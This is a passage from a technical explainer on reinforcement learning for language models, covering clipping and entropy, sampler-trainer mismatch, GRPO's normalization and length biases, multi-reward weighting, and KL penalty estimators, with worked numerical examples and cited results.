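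Chen and colleagues show that random steps change entropy even without a clip, through the same kind of curvature that moved the average probability from 0.9 to 0.897. With two actions, expected entropy falls if the preferred action has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is higher. Correct rewards also usually lower entropy, because the model learns to avoid wrong answers.

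The practical effect is on variety. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real rewards and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Clip limits | Solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Lower only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Upper only | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Each figure averages three runs, which varied by several points. Removing the upper limit seems to have let the model solve more problems at least occasionally, without changing how often a typical attempt was right. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* explains that DAPO, another GRPO variant, had already raised the upper limit because it held back unlikely tokens.

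Lower entropy doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In Chen's experiments, accuracy on MATH-500 could rise whether entropy rose or fell. When the same Qwen model trained with clipping on harder competition problems, entropy fell as the model became more confident, but accuracy stayed poor. Removing the clip can make training unstable. Without it, the distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed.

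### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

So far, π_old has been the policy that produced the samples. In most large systems this is only approximately true, because one program generates responses quickly and another computes gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two programs can assign clearly different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical parameters. The programs round numbers differently and perform operations in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small, but for a few tokens it can be as large as 1, with one program assigning the token a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

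The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

Let q be the sampler's distribution and p the trainer's. The average update is then E_q[A∇log p], which is the policy gradient only if q = p. Suppose two actions both earn a reward of 1 and the program subtracts no baseline. If the trainer gives the first action a probability of 0.5 and the sampler gives it 0.6, the average update to θ is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training raises the first action's probability although both actions are equally good. If the sampler never changed, the trainer's probability would stop rising at 0.6. In practice the sampler regularly receives the trainer's new parameters. If its numerical error acts like a constant addition to θ, the sampler's probability always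 stays above the trainer's, and the trainer's approaches 1. In the first stop-gradient example, x likewise moved toward a target, 2x, that moved as x did.

Subtracting the average reward removes the effect in this example but not in longer responses. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the expected advantage is usually positive partway through a solution that is going well and negative after a mistake. The mismatch pulls the trainer towards the sampler's distribution when the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away when the expected advantage is negative. With random rewards, the expected advantage is zero at every point, so the effect averages out and the mismatch alone does not move training in a consistent direction.

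The mismatch also makes the denominator of PPO's ratio wrong. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the correct ratio as a product:

p_new/q_old = (p_new/p_old) × (p_old/q_old)

Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, then clip the ratio of the trainer's current probability to its old one. On the first step this ratio is 1 for every token, even if the trainer gives a token twice the probability that the sampler gave it. Dividing by the sampler's probability, q_old, would give the right ratio, but the clip would then remove some updates because of rounding errors, before the policy had changed.

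Multiplying each token's update by the second factor, k = p_old/q_old, corrects the distribution of that token given the text before it. However, a few very large values of k can dominate the batch. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues measured that exact correction made their bound on the error more than 20 times as large. Yao and colleagues therefore use truncated importance sampling, which replaces k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C. The cap makes updates steadier but introduces some bias.

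A fixed cap mostly affects tokens about which the model is unsure. If the two programs' log-odds for a token differ by d, then

k = p + (1 − p)e^d

where p is the trainer's probability. For d = 0.5, k is 1.32 when p is 0.5 but only 1.006 when p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, which limits the difference in log-odds equally at every level of confidence. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models. Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself, for example by using a more precise number format or by making the trainer use the same subnetworks as the sampler. Corrections for the mismatch are now part of common software, including the training library verl, as its *Rollout Correction* page describes.

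Which correction works best depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues compared rounding errors with staleness, which arises when the sampler keeps using old parameters while the trainer moves on. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. One sampler used 8-bit numbers, and the other kept the initial parameters throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with matched programs. The other results were:

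| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the sampler's average ∇log p at each position, so a constant advantage has no effect. It works well for rounding errors, which stay about the same size during training. Staleness, however, grows with every update, and the errors it causes feed into the next one.

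PPO failed with the stale sampler because of the denominator in its ratio. In this experiment, the denominator was the trainer's own probability just before each batch, so the ratio reset to 1 with each batch, however far the trainer had moved from the policy that produced the samples. Earlier work had found that PPO can work with stale samples, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of denominator. Their method clips the ratio of the trainer's current probability to its probability at the sampler's old parameters. It also adds score centering to address the rounding errors and updates the sampler's parameters when the ratios become too uneven. With the stale sampler, it reached 31.7%, close to the best result in the table.

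## Normalization and length weighting in GRPO

GRPO changes the policy gradient even when the clip never applies and the rewards are accurate. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this changes which function of the success rate training raises. Its original form also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which can leave the update without an effective objective. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is therefore only approximately right to describe methods from REINFORCE to GRPO as optimizing the same expected reward.

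### Three functions of the success rate

Suppose a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The expected reward is p, so the plain policy gradient's average update is ∇p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that other common methods follow the gradients of other increasing functions of p.

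One method samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Among correct responses, a response y has probability π(y)/p, so the average update is

Σ (π(y)/p)∇log π(y) = ∇p/p = ∇log p

where the sum covers only correct responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is close to √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Leaving aside length, clipping and the KL penalty, its average update is

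∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Each method therefore multiplies ∇p by a weight that depends on how hard the prompt is for the model:

| Method | Function it raises | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct responses only | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a difficulty bias. But ∇p is small for these prompts. If each prompt has its own parameter θ, with p = σ(θ), GRPO's average step in θ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. The model therefore still learns fastest from prompts of medium difficulty, but the step at p = 0.5 is only about 5 times the step at p = 0.01, compared with about 25 times under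 the plain policy gradient.

Small groups reduce the extra weight further. At p = 0.01, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct response, so they produce no update. By Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups, the weight at p = 0.01 falls from 100 to about 15 for training on correct responses only, and from 10 to about 3.7 for GRPO.

### When prompts compete

All three functions increase with p, so a policy that answers every prompt correctly is the best under all of them. Their optimal policies differ when the model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others.

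Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of prompt apart. It tries technique A with probability x and technique B otherwise. Technique A always solves the first kind, which makes up 40% of prompts, and B solves the second kind 80% of the time. Neither works on the other kind, so the success rates are x and 0.8(1 − x). The best value of x depends on the function:

| Method | Best x | First kind solved | Second kind solved | Overall |
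|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0 | 0% | 80% | 48.0% |
| GRPO | 0.2 | 20% | 64% | 46.4% |
| Correct responses only | 0.4 | 40% | 48% | 44.8% |

All three rows use the same reward. With the plain policy gradient, the model stops solving prompts of the first kind, while with GRPO it still solves a fifth of them but has an overall accuracy 1.6 points lower.

A large model can distinguish most prompts, so its conflicts are probably milder than this one. The weights still affect which prompts improve first, and training usually stops before every prompt has improved as far as it can. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function to p itself. They compare the choice to picking between two standard classifier losses, where the better one depends on the task.

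### Dividing by length

In the original GRPO, a response with T tokens and advantage A contributes (A/T)∇log π(response) to the update. The program in effect uses A/T as the advantage. If half the responses are correct, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are:

| Response | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
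| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

Both wrong responses earned 0, but each token in the long one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one does. Liu and colleagues conclude that training favors short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

The two effects can cancel. If response length is set first and is unrelated to correctness, short responses receive 0.005 half the time and −0.005 the other half. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong samples roughly balance, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses at once. Wrong answers in particular can grow only if the model can lengthen them separately from correct ones, for example by continuing to write after a mistake.

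Liu's team tested a version called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward leveled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the two models had similar accuracy, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter. The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

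Smaller measurements also show wrong answers growing longer. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct one stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with this weighting, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable. Training was stable for a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its responses to any one prompt varied less in length, so dividing by length gave them more equal weights.

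Many people took the growing responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that length bias may also have contributed, but any effect was probably small, judging by their own figures. Between the base model and R1-Zero, correct responses grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have lengthened wrong responses more. The comparison is rough because the two models fail on different problems.

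PPO's published objective does not divide by length, but Liu's team found that all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where packed sequences all have the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss.

A similar error affected ordinary fine-tuning. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, a program splits it into parts and adds up their gradients before taking a step, which should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. In October 2024, developers reported a bug in widely used training software, including Hugging Face's Transformers library. The software averaged the loss over the tokens in each part and then averaged the parts. If one part has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller part counts nine times as much as one in the larger part.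 Fine-tuning has no negative advantages, so the bug made models fit short examples more closely. The fix was to divide the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

### When length weighting lowers the success rate

In reinforcement learning the damage can go further. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, constructs a case in which dividing by length makes the average update reduce the probability of success. A policy chooses among three responses, and 90% of its choices are correct:

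| Response | Probability | Length | Reward minus average | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Short and correct | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long and correct | 0.8 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Each response has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The update raises a response's score if its value in the last column is above the policy's average of 0.0099, and lowers it otherwise. The long correct response and the wrong response are both below this average, so both scores fall. The long correct response's score falls almost four times as fast because the policy chooses it so often. The short correct response gains most of the probability that the long one loses, but the wrong response gains some too.

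Such reversals require very unequal lengths. Schwab checked 1,176 policies of this kind and found no reversals when the long responses were 10 times as long as the short one, but 156 when they were 100 times as long. A poor initial direction can still lead to a good result. In a larger simulation, length weighting first lowered the average reward from 0.855 to 0.850 and later raised it to 0.971, while the unweighted method reached 0.955 with the same number of samples.

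Schwab also applies the cross-derivative test. The length-weighted update is the gradient of a function only if every small parameter change that preserves the average reward also preserves the average of 1/T, except where one of these averages cannot change at all. The three-response policy does not meet this condition. So with a single binary reward, where dividing by the standard deviation only changes GRPO's effective objective, dividing by length can leave GRPO without one.

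### Tokens that several responses share

Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens to these shared tokens. The text before each shared token is identical, so every response contributes the same gradient for it, multiplied by its own weight and advantage. Their Proposition 1 states that the total is this gradient multiplied by

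Σ ωᵢAᵢ

where the sum covers the responses that share the opening, and ωᵢ is the response's weight in the loss times its importance ratio.

If all responses share the opening and have equal weights, the weighted advantages sum to zero, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. This is reasonable, since a shared opening cannot explain why only some responses were correct. Suppose two correct responses have 100 tokens each, two wrong ones have 300 each, and the advantages are 1 and −1. With weights of 1/T, where T is the response's length in tokens, the sum is 2/100 − 2/300, or about 0.013, so the update makes the opening more likely. If the lengths are swapped, the update makes it less likely by the same amount.

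Averaged over many groups, these changes cancel between openings that lead to the same mix of lengths and results. A consistent effect needs openings that differ in this respect, such as one that usually leads to a brief answer. Fontana and colleagues point out that training may then shape a model's style in ways unrelated to the quality of its answers. Of the ten methods they compare, five divide by each response's own length. One of these is the version of GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2, which no longer divides by the standard deviation. (The paper's other two propositions concern the Adam optimizer.)

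When all weights are equal, the sum for n responses that share an opening is proportional to n times the difference between their average reward and the group's average. Sullivan and Koller (2025) build the main theorem of *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* on this result. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, while GRPO usually has only a score for the final answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO's loss equals that of a method that scores each shared stretch of tokens by the average reward of the responses that contain it. The proof assumes that all tokens in a group have equal weight and that training makes one update per batch.

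The theorem regroups the terms of the loss and leaves the update unchanged. It would also hold for REINFORCE with the group's average as a baseline. The regrouping's importance depends on how much text the responses share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. The other groups include some in which just two responses shared a single token, but they found that the shared portion grew considerably during training.

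They regard the factor n as a flaw. In one of their examples, three of six responses share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The responses with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so the update makes that opening less likely even though the best response begins with it. Their modified method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by n.

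The factor n is correct, though, for raising expected reward. The policy currently does worse than average after this opening, so using the opening more often would lower the expected reward until the policy learned to continue it better. Dividing by n departs from the policy gradient but can help a model find a rare good continuation. Sullivan and Koller tested this with a small model that chose left or right four times. One path gave a reward of 1, the others with the same first step gave −1, and the rest gave 0.7. Late in training, GRPO models never took the best path, while λ-GRPO models took it 75% of the time.

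On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. The average for a small Llama model rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it. Some of these benchmarks are small, with margins of error of up to 9 points.

### Is the group's average a biased baseline?

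In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, since other groups produce no update. They prove that the average reward in these groups overstates the success rate on hard prompts and understates it on easy ones.

If each response is correct with probability p = 0.1, all the responses in a group of eight are wrong 43% of the time. In the mixed groups, the average reward is about 0.176, well above 0.1. A wrong response should have an advantage of −0.1 but receives −0.168 on average in a mixed group, while a correct response should have 0.9 but receives 0.7875.

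As Yang and colleagues state, this bias exists only if one leaves out the groups that produce no update. When those groups count as zeros, a wrong response receives −0.0875 on average. This is seven eighths of −0.1, and 0.7875 is likewise seven eighths of 0.9. The factor arises because the average each response is compared with includes its own reward. The factor is the same for every prompt, so it acts like a slightly smaller step size. If the program replaces uninformative groups with groups for other prompts, all prompts' average contributions grow by the same factor. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update therefore still follows the expected reward.

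The remedy strengthens the advantages of correct responses to hard prompts and of wrong responses to easy ones, and weakens the others. A prompt counts as hard if the model does worse on it than its recent average. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO, this raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and average scores also rose for the two other models and two other algorithms tested. These gains are evidence that emphasizing rare successes can help, but only weak evidence that the original estimate was harmful, because the remedy also changes the function of p that training raises.

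*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to using the group's average as the baseline. With graded scores, a wrong answer can have a positive advantage if the rest of the group did even worse. For example, if four wrong answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the last has an advantage of 0.75. The paper keeps the baseline from falling below the lowest score that counts as correct, and reports better results on tasks outside the training domain. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so the benefit must come from how individual updates behave, or from the small bias that arises when a response's own score helps determine whether the limit applies.

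### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for readability. The coefficients in the sum look like statements of relative importance, but a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies between responses. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in large groups, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

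σᵢ/σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the sum. For two rewards with equal coefficients and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98.

Ichihara's team trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO stopped using Japanese and returned simplified English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. Their alternative, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The results for the Llama model were:

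| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column comes from another language model that judged overall quality. GRPO scored highest on the written reward, the sum of the two scores, with 1.50 against 1.35 for MO-GRPO, so the poor translations were mainly due to using that sum as the reward. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had the same problem to a lesser degree. MO-GRPO produced better translations because it departed from the written reward.

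For a single prompt, GRPO's average update points in the direction that raises the sum of the rewards fastest, because it divides all the rewards by the same number. But that number changes as the model learns. For two independent binary rewards with success rates p₁ and p₂, each with its own parameter, the update's cross-derivatives are equal only when p₁ = p₂. The update is therefore not the gradient of any objective, although it still raises p₁ + p₂.

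In this case, MO-GRPO does have an effective objective, which is to increase 2 arcsin √p₁ + 2 arcsin √p₂, so the weights in the first table apply to each reward separately. If responses are correct 1% of the time and polite 50% of the time, correctness has a weight of 10 and politeness a weight of 2, whatever coefficients the developers wrote.

GDPO, a related method from 2026, also normalizes each reward separately. Its designers were concerned that GRPO loses information when it normalizes the total. In a group of two, for instance, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the better response earned one more reward than the other or two more. Separate normalization avoids this, but it cancels any coefficient applied beforehand. Multiplying a safety reward by 10 before this step doesn't change the training, so a developer has to apply the coefficient to the normalized reward instead.

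## KL penalties and their estimators

GRPO's written objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty measures distance by the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sum covers all responses y. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them changes its value. Most researchers call this order the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL, though some papers use the names the other way round. A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence from samples. Some common estimates have the right value on average but the wrong gradient.

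### The best policy under the penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue text in a style that human raters preferred. They fitted a scoring model r to the raters' choices and then used the reward

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The average of R over the policy's own responses is the expected score minus β times the reverse KL. Putting everything under one logarithm gives

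J = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)))

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its sum Z. Call the result π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z,  J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Since Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, the best policy is π*. For each response, π* multiplies the reference probability by an exponential function of the response's reward.

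Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the good response by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ and the probability is 99.96%. Two responses with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other at any β.

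### A posterior or a reward maximizer?

Bayesian updating has the same form. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the reference policy as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. For example, if a chatbot gets a reward of minus infinity for swearing and 0 for everything else, π* is the original model's distribution given that it doesn't swear. Recent work still uses the result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof.

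Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak et al. argue that this is undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce varied text rather than repeat its single best sentence. They add that methods which minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that penalized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

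π* still maximizes the expected value of R, but R depends on the policy's own probabilities, so π* is not a reward maximizer in the usual sense. In the example with β = 0.5, a perfectly trained model gives the zero-reward response 55% of the time, so calling it a reward maximizer would lead to wrong predictions about its behavior.

But the Bayesian description puts no limit on how far the reward can change the model. Suppose a nonsensical response has a reference probability of one in a million, but a flaw in the scoring model gives it 1 point more than any other response. At β = 0.05 its odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, so π* chooses it more than 99% of the time and is almost the same policy as the reward maximizer.

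The Bayesian description applies to the point where training converges, but developers usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian result but notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given KL distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why expected reward in such training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

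A bug in Ziegler's project shows how the two parts of the objective work together. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Negating all of R would give −r + β log(π/π_ref), which rewards text that the original model finds unlikely and would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals canceled for the penalty and left

−r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

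This is an ordinary penalized objective for the opposite of the intended reward, and its best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)e^(−r(y)/β). Training correctly optimized the objective in the code, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that raters liked least. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

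### Three estimators and two places to put them

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, described three ways to estimate the reverse KL from a response y that the policy has sampled. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log w,  k2 = ½(log w)²,  k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy, so the average of k3 is also the KL divergence. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. The average of k2 is not exactly the KL divergence, but it is close when the two policies are similar.

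Each estimator can go in the loss, where the program differentiates it, or in the reward, where the program treats it as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π. The choice matters because the average of an estimator k changes with the parameters in two ways:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k∇log π]

Changing the policy's parameters changes both the value of k for each response and how often the policy produces that response, so the gradient of E[k] is the sum of E[∇k] and E[k∇log π]. Automatic differentiation of a loss containing k gives only E[∇k], because the program has already drawn the samples. Putting k in the reward gives only E[k∇log π].

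Take two responses, A and B, with policy probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and reference probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. One parameter θ, the log-odds of A, controls the policy. The reverse KL is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 × log 4 = 0.222, so descent makes A less likely and moves the policy back towards the reference. The estimators give:

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
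|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

When k1 is in the loss, its derivative is ∇log π, because the reference policy doesn't depend on θ. This derivative is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average is zero for any policy, so the term adds noise to the updates but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference.

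Although k2 is a biased estimator of the reverse KL, its derivative, log(π/π_ref)∇log π, averages to exactly the KL's gradient.

The derivative of k3 is (1 − w)∇log π. Its average is the gradient of the forward KL, which in this example is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this regularizing effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term w − 1, which is included to reduce noise. Doubling that term leaves the estimator's average at 0.193 but doubles the average gradient to 0.6.

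When k3 is used in the reward, it pushes the policy away from the reference. Its value is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so training penalizes B more, even though the policy already chooses B less often than the reference does. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss corrects this, because the two gradients add up to 0.222, the exact gradient of the KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gets the same result from the loss alone by multiplying k3 by π/sg(π), where sg is a stop-gradient. This factor always equals 1, but its derivative is ∇log π, so differentiating the product also produces the gradient that k3 would contribute through the reward.

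*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties by the coefficient that multiplies ∇log π. It proves that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient if the samples come from the current policy and the whole response is treated as a single choice. Both have the coefficient −log w, while k3 in the loss has 1 − w. The two coefficients are nearly equal when w is close to 1. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference does, they are 4.6 and 0.99, so k3 pulls the policy back much less strongly. If the policy makes it one hundredth as likely, they are −4.6 and −99, and one such sample can dominate an update under k3.

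### Where GRPO comes to rest

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Without a reward, this leads to the same policy as the reverse KL, since the forward and reverse KL are both smallest when the policy equals the reference. With a reward, it leads to a different policy. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small problem where they could compute the best policies exactly. Training with k3 in the loss converged to the best policy for the forward KL, not to π*.

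Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived GRPO's resting policy, leaving out clipping and treating each response as a single choice. Let A(y) be the expected advantage of response y and Ā the policy's average. At rest, the reward and the penalty must balance for every response:

A(y) − Ā = β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))

Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − x),  x = (A(y) − Ā)/β

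Here 1/(1 − x) replaces the exponential function, and the two are close when x is small. GRPO's normalization also makes A(y) depend on the other responses.

For the earlier example, in which the good response has a reference probability of 10%, the formulas give these final probabilities for it:

| β | Exponential form (π*) | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 17.1% | 33.6% |
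| 0.5 | 45.1% | 58.5% | 83.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% | 99.2% |

With a small β, GRPO gives the bad response more probability than π* does, 8.9% instead of 0.04% in groups of two. With a larger β, it favors the good response more strongly than π* does, especially if the reference policy rarely chose it. At β = 0.5, a good response with a reference probability of one in a million would have a probability of 0.0007% under π*. The policy where GRPO settles gives it about 50% in groups of two and 80% in very large groups, though training might never reach that policy because the model would first have to sample the response. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in the training library TRL, the better of two answers ends with a probability above 96% in groups of two, whatever its initial probability, as long as that was above zero.

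Recovering the exponential form of π* requires changing the normalization as well as correcting the KL gradient. Vojnovic and Yun show that if very large groups use the true reverse KL but still divide by the standard deviation, the better answer's probability goes to 1 when β is small. In the example, β = 0.5 is already small enough. As the probability approaches 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward's effect on the log-odds shrink more slowly than the penalty's, so the penalty never offsets it.

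### Tokens that affect later penalties

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Adding the penalty to the loss token by token, as GRPO does, leaves out part of the gradient, even with the k2 estimator.

Suppose the first token is either A or B, and both the policy and the reference choose each half the time. After A, the policy continues exactly like the reference, but after B, its divergence from the reference is 1. The expected total divergence equals the probability of B, so descending the full gradient makes B less likely. The slope with respect to B's log-odds is 0.25. The per-token loss has no gradient at the first token because the two policies agree there. It corrects how the policy continues after B but does not make B less likely. As with forecasts that influence events, the update omits an indirect effect,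 in this case the first token's effect on later divergence.

Putting k1 in the reward includes this effect, because each token's gradient then depends on the penalties of all later tokens. It also corrects for samples from a slightly older policy, since PPO multiplies the reward signal by the importance ratio. Liu and colleagues note that implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually omit this correction.

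GRPO creates a separate problem for penalties in the reward, because it divides the total reward by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two correct responses with penalties of 0.001 and 0.003, the advantages are 1 and −1, whereas they would both be zero without the penalties. That gap is as large as the one between a correct and a wrong answer, and lowering β doesn't shrink it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, likewise argue that adding the penalty before normalization distorts GRPO's objective. Their alternative, FRPO, first computes the advantages from the correctness rewards alone. It then subtracts β times the sum of k1 over the current and all later tokens. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results were:

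| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Penalty in the reward | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49.5% | 50.9% | Collapsed | 52.2% |
| 4 billion | 59.1% | 68.3% | Collapsed | 66.6% |
| 30 billion | 64.6% | 61.8% | Collapsed | 72.6% |

The collapse in all three models fits the argument about normalization. The evidence for including later tokens is weaker because FRPO did worse than the ordinary penalty in the 4-billion-parameter model.

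### Testing the placements

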